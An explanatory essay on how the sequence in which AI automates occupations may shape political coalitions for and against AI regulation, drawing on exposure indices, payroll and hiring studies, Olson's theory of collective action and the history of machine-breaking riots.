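# How the order in which occupations are automated shapes political coalitions over AI regulation

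## Why might the order of automation matter for AI regulation?

Automation, the use of machines to do work that people did before, has never reached every occupation at once, and the people it reaches first have differed from one wave to the next. Weaving machines in the early Industrial Revolution took work from specialised craftsmen. From the 1970s, as computers spread through firms, they took over routine work, which follows explicit rules, in factories and offices. Many of these workers earned middling wages, and the decline of their jobs shrank the middle class, as Gallego and Kurer (2022) recount in *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, a review of research on technology and voting. Generative AI, software that produces text, code and images on request, now reaches tasks that earlier machines did not, such as programming, drafting and analysis.

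Experts disagree about how many jobs AI will eliminate. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, thinks AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, reports that many economists take the prospect of mass unemployment seriously. But Free Systems' newsletter essay *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (May 2026) reports that economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected unemployment of only around 5 per cent, or 6 per cent in 2030 if AI advances rapidly.

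The order in which occupations lose jobs to AI, here called the sequence, could matter for regulation because occupations differ in politically important ways, such as income, party, where their members vote, and whether they have a union or a licensing board. A country in which programmers and paralegals lose work first may end up with different laws from one in which cashiers and truck drivers do. Some researchers and governments also fear that the most capable AI systems could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction or could escape human control, and rules against those dangers need political support too. Anton Leicht, in *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, expects job losses to crowd such dangers out of the debate, because voters see lay-offs around them and parties are experienced at campaigning on jobs.

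### Tasks, occupations and lost jobs

An occupation is made up of tasks, and AI takes over individual tasks. A commercial lawyer, for example, searches for precedents, summarises documents, drafts contracts, advises clients, negotiates and argues in court. AI can do much of the searching, summarising and drafting, but it does not argue in court. An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. If the lawyer spends six hours of a ten-hour day on such tasks, exposure is roughly 60 per cent.

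That figure doesn't show whether lawyers will gain or lose. Displacement is the loss of jobs, hiring or pay because AI does the work, and a highly exposed occupation can avoid it. In *Which Jobs will AI Take?*, the economist Arnold Kling doubts that AI will shrink the legal profession much, because lawyers make work for one another. If AI lets one lawyer handle twice as many cases, somebody has to answer those cases. Gallego and Kurer point out that cost and law can also keep employers from using a tool that works.

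Automation can also spare a profession's current members but hurt the people who hoped to join it. German factories that installed robots kept their existing workers, at lower pay, and did not hire younger ones. Something similar could happen at a law firm, with partners earning more while graduates fail to find junior posts. The same technology would then help some lawyers and hurt others at the same time, making any simple claim about how lawyers will react unreliable.

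The order in which jobs are exposed to AI also doesn't determine the order in which they are displaced. The economists Alex Imas and Soumitra Shukla, whose argument Free Systems takes up, observe that a job made of many different tasks is hard to automate completely. A job with few tasks can disappear once a machine does those tasks well. Some simple jobs that AI does badly today might therefore disappear before complex jobs in which it already does half the work.

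### Four kinds of response

Governments can also respond by retraining people or by speeding adoption up. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, studied speeches in 33 national parliaments and found that, when legislators discuss AI and work, more than half of the responses they mention concern promoting and investing in the technology. Four other responses either restrict AI or pay for the damage:

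- Deployment restrictions are rules on where and how people may use AI, such as a required human sign-off or a ban in one profession. Illinois in 2025 prohibited the use of AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals, according to Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), a think-tank study of policies on AI and work.
- Infrastructure restrictions limit the building of what AI runs on, chiefly data centres. In July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul halted large new data centres in New York for up to a year, the first statewide halt in the United States, as ABC11 reported in *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026).
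- Safety regulation covers the development and release of the most capable models and aims to prevent catastrophic harm, through testing, audits, incident reports or pauses. California's legislature passed a bill of this kind, SB 1047, in 2024; Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and signed a narrower one a year later.
- Compensation means payments or insurance for people who lose work, and it leaves the technology unrestricted. The United States decades ago set up trade adjustment assistance for workers who lose their jobs to imports, and in 2025 Anthropic floated an equivalent for automation.

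A deployment restriction protects one identifiable group, so a threatened occupation has a reason to ask for it, whereas safety regulation protects everybody a little and no occupation in particular. Infrastructure restrictions can attract people who have nothing else in common. Hochul's order is based on worries about the electricity grid and the environment. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centres with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez a few months after releasing a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs. A householder with a rising electricity bill and a programmer who fears for her job can back the same measure, and so form a coalition even though their reasons differ.

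### From a capable machine to a law

Automation can lead to regulation through a series of steps. AI becomes able to do a task, firms adopt it, and some workers lose out. Those workers notice, blame AI, want a rule, and organise. A party then takes up their demand, and a legislature passes a law limiting the AI. The process can stop at any step, and the order in which occupations are automated could affect nearly every step after the first.

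AI adoption already depends on politics. Licensing rules can delay AI in courts, hospitals and schools, and a profession with allies in the legislature can ask for more such rules. Kling thinks lawyers have so much political power that it is hard to take income away from them. The occupations best able to protect themselves may therefore not be among the first to lose work. If so, early job losses will tend to fall on those least able to prevent them, and political power will partly determine the order of automation as well as being affected by it.

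Whether workers who lose out to AI blame it depends on how the losses happen. Gallego and Kurer conclude, with some caution, that workers hurt by earlier automation partly blamed foreign trade and immigration instead. Blaming trade and immigration gave them human opponents and simple remedies, such as tariffs and border controls, and populist parties were keen to talk about both issues. Technological change is also gradual, while a sudden and visible shock is easier to turn into a political issue. The collapse of one occupation within a year gives people a clear example to point to, which the gradual loss of the same number of jobs across fifty occupations may not.

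Workers can also blame AI for job losses it did not cause. In May 2026 Meta laid off 8,000 employees and cited a pivot to AI. Brookings notes that some observers regard such lay-offs across the technology industry as "AI washing", a cover for having hired too many people. Workers' beliefs about the cause matter more politically than the actual cause, so they could demand limits on AI over lay-offs it did not produce.

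People who agree that AI threatens them may still want different remedies. Some may accept compensation, while others want to keep their jobs. *What is Work For?* (2026) surveyed workers in four countries, grouped them by what they value in a job, and asked what AI would do to their country's political system. "Transactional" workers were the most pessimistic, at 0.19 standard deviations above the average, and "status-driven" workers were the least, at 0.16 below it. That gap of 0.35 standard deviations is modest, and pessimism about politics is not the same as demand for regulation. But it gives some reason to doubt that colleagues who face the same threat will ask for the same remedy.

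Parties then choose which complaints to adopt. Workers at risk from automation have leaned towards the radical right in several countries, yet Chueri and Törnberg found that radical-right parties sided with the mainstream right in favour of AI adoption. The order of automation matters here because it determines which party's voters are harmed first. If they are mostly urban graduates who vote Democratic, as in one popular forecast, Democrats have more reason than Republicans to listen to them, and limits on AI could become a one-party cause.

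Such an alignment could outlast the conditions that produced it. Leicht forecasts two phases in *AI & Jobs*. At first, AI behaves like earlier automation, and new jobs absorb many of the people who lose old ones. Perhaps five years later, it begins to outcompete people in so many fields that they have few jobs left to move to. Parties would carry their positions from the first phase into the second. Stable employment in the early years would also make those who had warned of mass displacement look wrong just as their proposals were becoming necessary.

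The links need not happen in strict order, either. Chueri and Törnberg stress that parties already argue over AI and work before anyone knows how its effects will be distributed. Workers in an occupation can also organise in response to a forecast.

### Olson on who organises

The standard account of why some groups organise and others do not comes from the economist Mancur Olson. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued against the assumption that people with a common interest will act on it together. A rule that helps a group helps every member, including those who did nothing to win it, so each member does best by leaving the effort to others. In a large group, nobody makes the effort, even when all the members agree on the goal. In a later dictionary article, *collective action* (2008), Olson explains that someone who acts alone for a group of ten identical members receives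 a tenth of the benefit, while in a group of a million they receive a millionth.

In an invented example, an AI service could replace a licensed occupation in one American state. Each of the occupation's 20,000 members would lose $20,000 a year, and each of the state's 10 million consumers would save $50. A ban on the service would therefore cost consumers $500 million a year and save the occupation's members $400 million. But a campaign contribution pays off for an individual only if it is less than the amount she has at stake multiplied by the increase in the chance of winning. No consumer would give $50, since that is the most she could get back in a year. A member of the occupation would give $500 if it raised the chance of a ban by more than 2.5 percentage points.

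One contribution among 20,000 makes almost no difference to the outcome, though, so the practitioner also has reason not to take part. The common summary of Olson's argument, that small groups with much at stake beat large groups with little, is right about consumers, but almost every occupation is a large group by his standards. He argued that large groups organise only when they can reward or punish members individually, through what he called selective incentives. A union can make membership a condition of employment, a bar association can decide who practises law, and professional bodies offer journals, referrals and insurance. Lobbying is a by-product of organisations that people join for these other reasons. On Olson's account, this is why doctors and lawyers usually organised before labour unions emerged, and skilled workers before unskilled ones.

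Olson's theory suggests that most people threatened by AI will struggle to organise. In 1965 he listed white-collar workers, along with consumers and migrant farm labourers, among the large groups with no organisation to look after their interests. Brookings finds that in the United States today, workers in jobs more exposed to AI are less likely to belong to a union. Unemployed people find it even harder to organise because they have no workplace to gather at and no job that a union could make conditional on membership. People trying to enter a closed profession, such as graduates who never get a junior post at a law firm, usually lack selective incentives to organise as well. An occupation should therefore find it easiest to organise while its members still have their jobs.

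The handful of companies that develop the leading AI models are on the other side of the argument. They are a small group in Olson's sense, each with an enormous stake, so they can pay for a lobby without selective incentives. Olson argued that single industries do well on narrow questions such as a tariff or a tax loophole, but less well on questions that divide the whole nation, where they face organised labour and other large organisations.

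His argument also largely doesn't apply to voting, which takes so little effort that people do it without weighing the return. Office workers with no union can still vote a government out. Others may join them, since the economist George Stigler noticed in 1973 that vote swings after a downturn are far larger than the number of people it directly hurts. Free Systems cites later work that attributes this to voters judging the economy by the fortunes of people like themselves. For any of this to affect AI policy, the issue must be salient, meaning that it influences how people actually vote and not only what they tell pollsters.

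### Two rival expectations

Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, is fairly confident that regulation will come sooner if AI affects educated, well-connected workers first. His research centre estimates that 9.3 million American jobs are vulnerable to AI, with politically important concentrations in the suburbs of Philadelphia, Atlanta, Phoenix and Detroit, all in states that decide presidential elections. He calls these and similar places the Wired Belt. In the *Financial Times* essay *America's coming revolt is in the 'wired belt'*, he argued that workers who lost their jobs to trade in earlier decades became invisible because they had neither professional networks nor media fluency. He told Angelo (2026), in *Forget the Rust Belt or the Sun Belt*, that the workers now at risk "know their congressman's phone number".

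The Conversation's *Will the AI jobs revolution bring about human revolt too?* draws a similar contrast with the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s and who were politically marginal and poorly organised. In *When A.I. Comes for the Elites*, Peter Turchin states the principle behind both contrasts, which is that what matters is the social power of the people whom machines replace. His extreme example is the horse. Engines helped to cut the American horse population from 21 million to 3 million between 1900 and 1960, with hardly any effect on the country's politics.

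These arguments are based on who the workers are, not on evidence that such workers have won anything yet. Olson would reply that being able to reach a congressman doesn't give any one worker a reason to do the lobbying instead of leaving it to others.

The rival expectation is that the early losers will be too few or too divided to change the law, or will blame something other than AI. Most of the support for this comes from Gallego and Kurer, who report that the losers from digital technology have so far been a minority, while a larger group has gained from it and has tended to support the status quo. On this view, lawyers who lose work to AI will be outnumbered by colleagues who benefit from it. The Free Systems essay predicts a real backlash if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public has a clear story that AI is to blame, but concedes that the two-point figure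 is arbitrary.

The two expectations differ most clearly over timing. If Chakravorti is right, restrictions should follow soon after professional jobs begin to disappear, or even as soon as the threat becomes clear, and the best-connected occupations should get them first. If the sceptics are right, little will happen until the losses reach a much wider public, regardless of the status of the first people to lose their jobs.

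## Which occupations is AI reaching first?

Both expectations depend on who loses work first. By late 2026, the clearest job losses in the United States were among people in their early twenties looking for office work, while older staff in the same occupations had mostly kept their jobs. Young Americans in occupations less exposed to AI, many of them manual, had gained jobs. Economists base this picture on estimates of what AI could do in each occupation and on hiring and payroll records. The estimates cover a far larger and more varied group of workers than the records so far show to be affected.

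### Scoring an occupation by its tasks

Several later studies build on the exposure scores in *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). The researchers, most of them then at OpenAI, used a US government database of 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. For each task, they judged whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would let an average worker finish in half the time or less with no loss of quality. A task scores 1 if access to the model alone would be enough, 0.5 if someone would first have to build extra software around the model, and 0 if even that would not be enough. An occupation's exposure is the average of its task scores, with core tasks counting twice as much as supplemental ones.

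Customer service representatives are a good example because their work mixes conversation, paperwork and some handling of goods. The government database O*NET OnLine lists 13 tasks for them. The task scores in the table were assigned by hand, and another scorer could reasonably disagree with several of them.

| Task | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Talk with customers to give information, take orders or hear complaints | 0.5 | Software could suggest replies during the call |
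| Keep records of each contact | 1 | A model can summarise a transcript |
| Check that colleagues made the promised changes | 0.5 | Needs a link to company records |
| Answer enquiries and tell customers the result of a claim | 1 | A model can draft the messages |
| Work out charges and collect payments | 0.5 | Needs a link to the billing system |
| Fill in contract and change-of-address forms | 0.5 | Needs a link to the forms |
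| Refer unresolved grievances to other departments | 0.5 | Software could sort and forward them |
| Settle complaints with refunds, exchanges or bill adjustments | 0.5 | Software could issue refunds but not swap goods |
| Decide whether an insurance policy covers a loss | 0.5 | Many policies exceed the 2,000 words that the scoring rules allow |
| Sell additional services | 0 | Depends on persuading a person |
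| Compare returned goods with invoices | 0 | Somebody has to look at the goods |
| Gather information to judge whether a complaint is valid | 0.5 | Needs access to several sets of records |
| Recommend improvements to products and service | 1 | A model can draft these from complaint notes |

The scores add up to 7, and 7 divided by 13 gives the occupation an exposure of 54 per cent. This treats all the tasks as equally important. If comparing returned goods and recommending improvements were supplemental tasks and the rest were core, the result would be 13 divided by 24, which also rounds to 54 per cent.

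The 0.5 scores matter much more than the weights. Exposure would be 3 out of 13, or 23 per cent, if they counted as 0, and 11 out of 13, or 85 per cent, if they counted as 1. Eloundou and colleagues report all three versions, and their estimates for the whole economy also vary widely. They estimate that a language model alone could halve the time needed for about 15 per cent of American work tasks, rising to between 47 and 56 per cent with software built around it.

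Scoring also involves much judgment. Changing one task in the table by one step moves the result by almost four percentage points. People and OpenAI's GPT-4 model gave the same task the same label about two-thirds of the time. The people were mostly contractors with experience of judging AI output, not members of the occupations concerned, and the researchers admit that this could bias the results. The scoring rules also assume a model that can take in only 2,000 words at once, which is why the insurance task scores 0.5. Current models can read a whole policy, so a scorer today would probably give it a 1.

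National estimates of exposure to AI depend on the threshold the analyst chooses. Eloundou and colleagues estimate that 80 per cent of American workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, but only 19 per cent have at least half. A chart from DG Trésor, the French Treasury, shows estimates from several studies ranging from 5 to 60 per cent of jobs. Politicians can therefore find a credible estimate to cite whether they want to alarm voters about AI or reassure them.

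### Abilities and observed use

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans built an earlier index based on human abilities instead of tasks. They link AI applications, such as speech recognition and translation, to the abilities each occupation requires, and an occupation scores highly if it relies on abilities that AI is getting better at. Customer service work requires oral comprehension, clear speech and written expression, so it would score highly on this index too.

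The two methods can disagree about other occupations, though. A judge also needs oral comprehension, so better speech recognition raises the judge's ability-based score even if no court would let software hear a case. After accounting for pay and other measures of automation, Eloundou and colleagues found mostly no relationship between the ability-based score and their own. Anyone who predicts the order of automation from one index should therefore check whether the other gives the same order.

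Both methods describe what AI could do. In March 2026 Anthropic published a measure of what people use it for, called observed exposure. Anthropic starts with the 2023 task scores and counts a task as covered only if it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude, its AI model. Tasks that users hand over completely get full weight, and tasks on which Claude assists a person get half. Anthropic then averages the tasks in each occupation, weighted by the time workers spend on them.

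Computer programmers rank first, with AI use covering 75 per cent of their work. Customer service representatives are second, and data entry keyers, at 67 per cent, are also in the top ten. But across computing and mathematical occupations as a group, AI use covers only 33 per cent of tasks, although AI could in theory speed up 94 per cent. Legal restrictions, missing software and the need for human checks can all limit use. For example, a language model could help authorise drug refills, but Anthropic has not seen Claude used for this.

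Observed use seems a slightly better guide than theoretical scores to which jobs will shrink. For each additional ten percentage points of coverage, an occupation's projected growth from 2024 to 2034 is 0.6 points lower in US Bureau of Labor Statistics forecasts. The theoretical scores alone show no such relationship with those forecasts. However, the observed-use measure is biased because it includes only Anthropic's customers, who use Claude heavily for programming, and misses offices that rely on another company's AI.

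Forecasts of this kind also have a poor record. Anthropic cites a prominent study that judged about a quarter of American jobs vulnerable to offshoring. A decade later, employment in most of those jobs was still growing healthily.

### Who the exposed workers are

Exposure rises with education up to a bachelor's degree and then levels off. According to the human ratings in Eloundou and colleagues' study, average exposure is 10 per cent in occupations that require no formal qualification, 20 per cent in those that require a high-school diploma, 47 per cent in those that require a bachelor's degree and 41 per cent in those that require a doctorate or professional degree. Exposure also tends to rise with pay. Occupations that need almost no preparation have a median income of about $30,000 and an exposure of 6 per cent, while those that need two to four years of preparation have a median income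 of about $77,000 and an exposure of 47 per cent.

Industrial robots followed nearly the opposite pattern, because they took over physical work such as welding and assembly. Eloundou and colleagues found that their scores were negatively related to an earlier measure of exposure to robots and to a measure of routine manual work, so the jobs that robots can do tend to be less exposed to language models. Routine office work, which office software had already begun to automate, is positively related to exposure to language models.

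Exposed workers are more likely to be women. Anthropic compared the most exposed quarter of American workers with the 30 per cent whose occupations had no measured exposure, using survey data from just before ChatGPT's release. The exposed group was 16 percentage points more likely to be female and earned 47 per cent more on average. It was also older, and 17.4 per cent of its members had a graduate degree, compared with 4.5 per cent of the unexposed group. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l'IA* that women in France hold nearly 63 per cent of the 4.5 million most exposed jobs but make up 49.5 per cent of all employees. Accounting, administrative and secretarial staff come first in the French ranking.

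Those averages combine two different groups. Programmers and financial analysts are well paid and usually have degrees. Customer service representatives had a median wage of $44,770 in 2025 and usually need only a high-school diploma. The United States had 2.8 million of them in 2024, so they are a large part of the exposed workforce. Chakravorti's argument that the new losers will know their congressman's phone number fits programmers much better than call-centre workers or secretaries.

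Eloundou and colleagues find high exposure in industries that process information and low exposure in manufacturing, agriculture and mining. Exposed jobs should therefore cluster in cities and their suburbs, which fits Chakravorti's map, and be scarcer in the factory and mining towns that suffered most from earlier automation. Call centres and back offices fit this pattern less well, because firms often put them where wages and rents are low.

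### Why exposure can raise or lower pay

Workers who keep their jobs may earn more or less than before, depending partly on how much expertise their remaining tasks require, a point that Anthropic takes from work by David Autor and Neil Thompson. If AI answers all the routine enquiries at a call centre, the remaining calls are difficult, fewer people can handle them well, and the agents who stay can ask for higher pay. If AI instead tells any beginner how to solve the difficult problems, experience is worth less, the employer can hire almost anyone, and pay falls. AI might affect the same share of tasks in both cases.

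People in the same occupation also have different strengths. Lukas Freund and Lukas Mann model this in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (2025). In their model, each worker is better at some tasks than others, and automation changes how much of the working day each task takes up.

Suppose Ana and Ben have the same job title and the same AI exposure score. Ana produces $30 an hour when she deals with angry customers and $20 an hour on paperwork, while Ben produces $20 an hour with angry customers and $30 on paperwork. Each spends half the day on each task, so each produces an average of $25 an hour. AI then takes over the paperwork, and both spend the whole day with angry customers. Ana now produces $30 an hour and Ben $20. If pay follows output, her pay would rise by 20 per cent and his would fall by 20 per cent.

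In Freund and Mann's estimates for office and administrative work, people who specialise in processing information tend to leave and lose pay, while those who are good at dealing with customers and coordinating others tend to stay and earn more. Leaving may still be the best option for the first group. A union of call-centre workers would include both groups, and they would disagree about whether to resist the software.

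A high average exposure score can also have little effect on employment if exposure is uneven across tasks. Anthropic cites a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which the tasks in a job depend on one another, so employment may fall only once AI has reached all of them to some degree. In that model, an occupation can rank near the top for exposure for years without losing many jobs, then lose them quickly when AI reaches the last task.

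### What has happened to jobs

The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The paper uses monthly records from a fixed set of clients of the payroll company ADP, from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers at any one time. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, using the GPT-4 version of the task scores, and compares how employment changed in each.

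The researchers found no general loss of jobs. Employment across the sample rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and it rose by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. This left employment among the more exposed young workers 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups, up from a gap of 15 per cent in July 2025. The researchers found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

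Firms opened this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright. In occupations where AI mostly assists, employment has been flat or rising. Pay has barely changed. A policy brief from SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, shows with the same payroll data that customer service employment fell among the youngest workers but stayed fairly stable or grew among older ones.

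Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused these patterns. Some of the divergence between more and less exposed occupations began before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. It also shrinks when the researchers compare occupations with similar levels of education.

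That last result is hard to interpret. If something else hurt young graduates, such as a general fall in demand for them, comparing like with like rightly removes it from the estimate. But if AI hurts beginners by doing what they learned at university, the comparison removes part of AI's effect. Two findings favour the AI explanation. The gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it persists when the researchers exclude technology firms and computing jobs. AI is therefore a plausible cause, but the evidence doesn't establish how much of the 19 per cent is due to it.

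Anthropic instead used the US government's monthly household survey to compare unemployment among the most exposed workers and those with no exposure. It found no clear difference since late 2022, and estimates that it would have detected one of about one percentage point. People aged 22 to 25 were 14 per cent less likely than in 2022 to start a new job in an exposed occupation. That result is barely statistically significant, but it is in the same direction as the payroll data, and there was no such fall among workers over 25.

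French hiring follows a similar pattern. In October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI*, a post for the French central bank, that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since the end of 2022 in occupations whose tasks generative AI can most easily do or assist with. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Junior hiring in office occupations fell by 28 per cent, according to Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026).

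But fewer French workers are also leaving their jobs, and total employment at firms that say they use AI intensively is not significantly different from employment at other firms. People who already have a permanent contract are staying in their jobs, and fewer new people are joining them.

Another Banque de France publication, *AI is gaining ground in French firms* (2026), gives reason to be careful about blaming AI for all of this. At the start of 2026, more than two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI, but most had adopted general-purpose tools for support work such as sales and administration, and productivity gains were still limited. With gains this small, it would be surprising if AI had already removed tens of thousands of posts a year. Employers may be holding back on hiring because of what they expect AI to do soon, or something else may be depressing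 hiring.

Statistics Canada leans toward the second explanation. Its November 2026 study found little evidence that AI was to blame for the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Head Topics, in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), adds that hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. In the American payroll data, by contrast, young people in less exposed jobs did well.

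### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they count different things. The American payroll study counts employed young people, the French study counts new permanent contracts, and Anthropic's main test counts the unemployed. A graduate who never gets a first job lowers the first two figures but may not appear in the third, because the survey has no previous occupation to record for her and she may go back to university instead of looking for work. Measured unemployment can therefore stay low while entry-level jobs disappear.

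Both the American and the French results are about gaps between exposed and unexposed occupations. If hiring falls everywhere, as it did for young Canadians, the likely causes are ones that affect every employer, such as a weak economy, and AI can explain at most the additional fall in exposed jobs. A newspaper would be wrong to report the total fall in youth hiring as the effect of AI, and none of these researchers do so.

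Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?*, cites researchers who argue that working from home weakens employers' incentive to hire young people. In the French evidence, the more a job can be done from home, the easier it is to automate. If someone can do a job entirely on a laptop, its instructions and results are already digital, as a language model requires. The AI and remote-work explanations therefore predict losses in many of the same occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap after allowing for remote work, and they argue that remote work would not explain why the losses are concentrated where people use AI to automate.

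None of the studies finds that AI has reduced total employment, and the American and French studies both find the losses among young people who are not yet established in work. The studies disagree about how much of those losses AI has caused. If AI is the cause, the losses have so far differed more between age groups within an occupation than between occupations.

### Is there a sharp order at all?

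AI could master one group of tasks after another, each quite suddenly, or it could get gradually better at almost everything at once. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested which description fits better. They took 6,648 tasks that are at least partly text-based from the government's list, wrote realistic examples of each, and had 41 language models attempt them. People with experience of the work rated more than 60,000 answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or above meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

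Across all the models, 60 per cent of answers met that standard. About half were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27 per cent were better. The leading models' success rate on tasks that take a person 90 minutes rose from about 60 per cent in spring 2024 to over 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025.

The test of wave against tide is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The researchers fitted the equation

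log-odds of success = α + β × log₁₀(time a person needs)

where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A value of β far below zero means that a model does short tasks almost perfectly and fails at long ones, so a small improvement suddenly brings a new band of tasks within reach. A value near zero means that the model does moderately well at all lengths and improves on all of them together. The study found a β of −0.27. Earlier work by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, had produced −1.08 on programming and research tasks.

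The difference is large. If the model succeeds on a task 60 per cent of the time, its odds of success are 1.5. For a task ten times as long, a β of −0.27 implies odds of about 1.15 and a success rate of 53 per cent, while METR's figure implies odds of about 0.51 and a success rate of 34 per cent.

Mertens and colleagues suggest that their results differ from METR's because the type of work differs. METR's tasks, such as finding a bug, have a right answer, while most office tasks can be done acceptably in many ways. Programming might therefore experience something closer to a wave, even if other office work does not. In their data, success rates fell faster with task length for computing tasks than for administrative ones, though much less steeply than METR found.

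The results by type of job also show that AI is not advancing steadily from simple occupations to difficult ones, or the reverse. Legal tasks had the lowest success rate, at 49.8 per cent, and tasks in installation, maintenance and repair had the highest, at 69 per cent. This does not mean that AI will reach mechanics before lawyers, because the study left out purely physical work, and writing up a repair is a small part of a mechanic's day.

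If progress continues at the same pace, the researchers project that by 2030 the leading models will succeed on 88 to 97 per cent of these tasks at the minimum acceptable standard. They call this a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow. The projection also does not cover adoption. Each test supplied all the information the model needed, whereas a real employer may have to collect it from old databases and colleagues. The models also could not open files, use other software or ask a client questions, and had to keep answers under 700 words. Current systems can do several of these things, so the test probably understates what they can do in an office.

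If AI becomes capable in most kinds of office work at about the same time (a "rising tide"), costs, laws and managers' choices would largely determine the order of job losses. A rising tide would also make a strong early backlash less likely, if Gallego and Kurer are right about gradual change. Losses could still come abruptly if many firms reorganise at once, for example in a recession.

### When manual work joins the queue

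The scores measure exposure to language models and leave out almost all physical work. Eloundou and colleagues list 34 occupations with no exposed tasks, including dishwashers, roofers' helpers, stonemasons and motorcycle mechanics. Anthropic reports that about 30 per cent of American workers are in occupations with no observed use of Claude. Automating physical work depends on vehicles and robots, which are developing on a separate timetable.

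Automation is furthest along in driving. Waymo, a sister company of Google, carries paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities. Progress in freight has been slower. In May 2025, Aurora began running trucks between Dallas and Houston without a driver, but it soon put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request. Aurora maintained that its system did not need the observer.

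Driving jobs could be automated quickly once such obstacles fall, because one task takes up most of the working day. A long-haul driver also inspects the vehicle, secures the load and deals with customers, but a haulage firm could give those duties to staff at either end of the route. No single task dominates a plumber's or an electrician's work in the same way. Each house is different, the pipes or wiring are behind walls, and the job involves diagnosis, dexterity and talking to the owner.

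Robots also spread more slowly than software because each one has to be manufactured, paid for, installed and repaired. Once a language model can write an insurance letter, every insurer can use it within weeks at very little extra cost, but robots that stack shelves have to be installed one shop at a time. Even if robots became as capable as people tomorrow, replacing manual workers would take years of investment. AI is therefore likely to reach manual workers after office workers, starting with drivers, though a sharp fall in the price of robots would shorten the gap. If this forecast is right, graduates and clerical staff will face the question of whether to restrict AI some years before most manual workers do.

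## How did earlier waves of automation change politics?

If AI reaches office workers before most manual workers, it will differ from the automation of the last fifty years, when machines and software replaced factory workers and clerks while most graduates gained. People who lost work in earlier waves reacted in different ways. English weavers and farm labourers, almost none of whom could vote, broke machines, while factory workers of the robot era could vote and mostly changed party instead. Neither group won a law limiting the technology.

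### Breaking machines

*Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) recounts how hand-loom weavers' earnings collapsed to bare subsistence as the power loom spread in the early Industrial Revolution, while factory owners hired children to tend the simpler machines. By the 1830s children made up about half of the textile workforce. The Luddites of 1811–13 wanted to stop the spread of machinery, and other workers petitioned Parliament to stop it. The government considered mechanisation vital to Britain's trade position and conceded nothing. It sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington had taken to the Peninsular War in 1808. Rulers in earlier centuries had often banned labour-saving machines because they feared unrest.

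Farm labourers rose up two decades later. Threshing, or beating grain loose from its husks, could provide up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-powered threshing machine let one worker do the work of five. Between 1830 and 1832, labourers and village craftsmen staged more than 3,000 riots across England. They burned farmhouses, drove out the officials who ran poor relief and sent landlords threatening letters signed by a mythical Captain Swing, according to a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019). In the second half of 1830 alone, they attacked 514 threshing machines.

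In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tried to determine whether threshing machines caused the riots or whether farmers had installed them in places that were already restless. They used newspaper advertisements and agricultural surveys to locate machines in 9,674 parishes, and court records and newspaper reports to locate riots. About 26.1 per cent of parishes with a recorded machine had a riot, compared with 13.6 per cent of those without one.

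That comparison could be wrong in either direction. Farmers may have avoided machines where they expected trouble, or unmeasured hardship may have accompanied both machines and anger. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and heavy clay made wheat hard to grow in Britain, so farmers on heavy soil bought fewer machines for reasons unrelated to politics. Before 1830, parishes with heavy soil had been no calmer than others. During the riots, after allowing for differences such as population density, a parish with only heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than a parish with none. If soil affected riots only through the machines, each recorded machine caused about 6.4 riots (0.218 ÷ 0.034).

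The estimate of 6.4 riots per machine is very imprecise. Its margin of error runs from about 3 to 9.5, and the upper half of that range is implausible, since at 6.4 riots each the roughly 600 recorded machines would have caused 3,800 riots, more than took place. The records also miss most machines. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had appeared in the advertisements used as records. Each machine therefore probably caused far fewer than 6.4 riots. The evidence that machines caused unrest is much stronger than the evidence on how much they caused.

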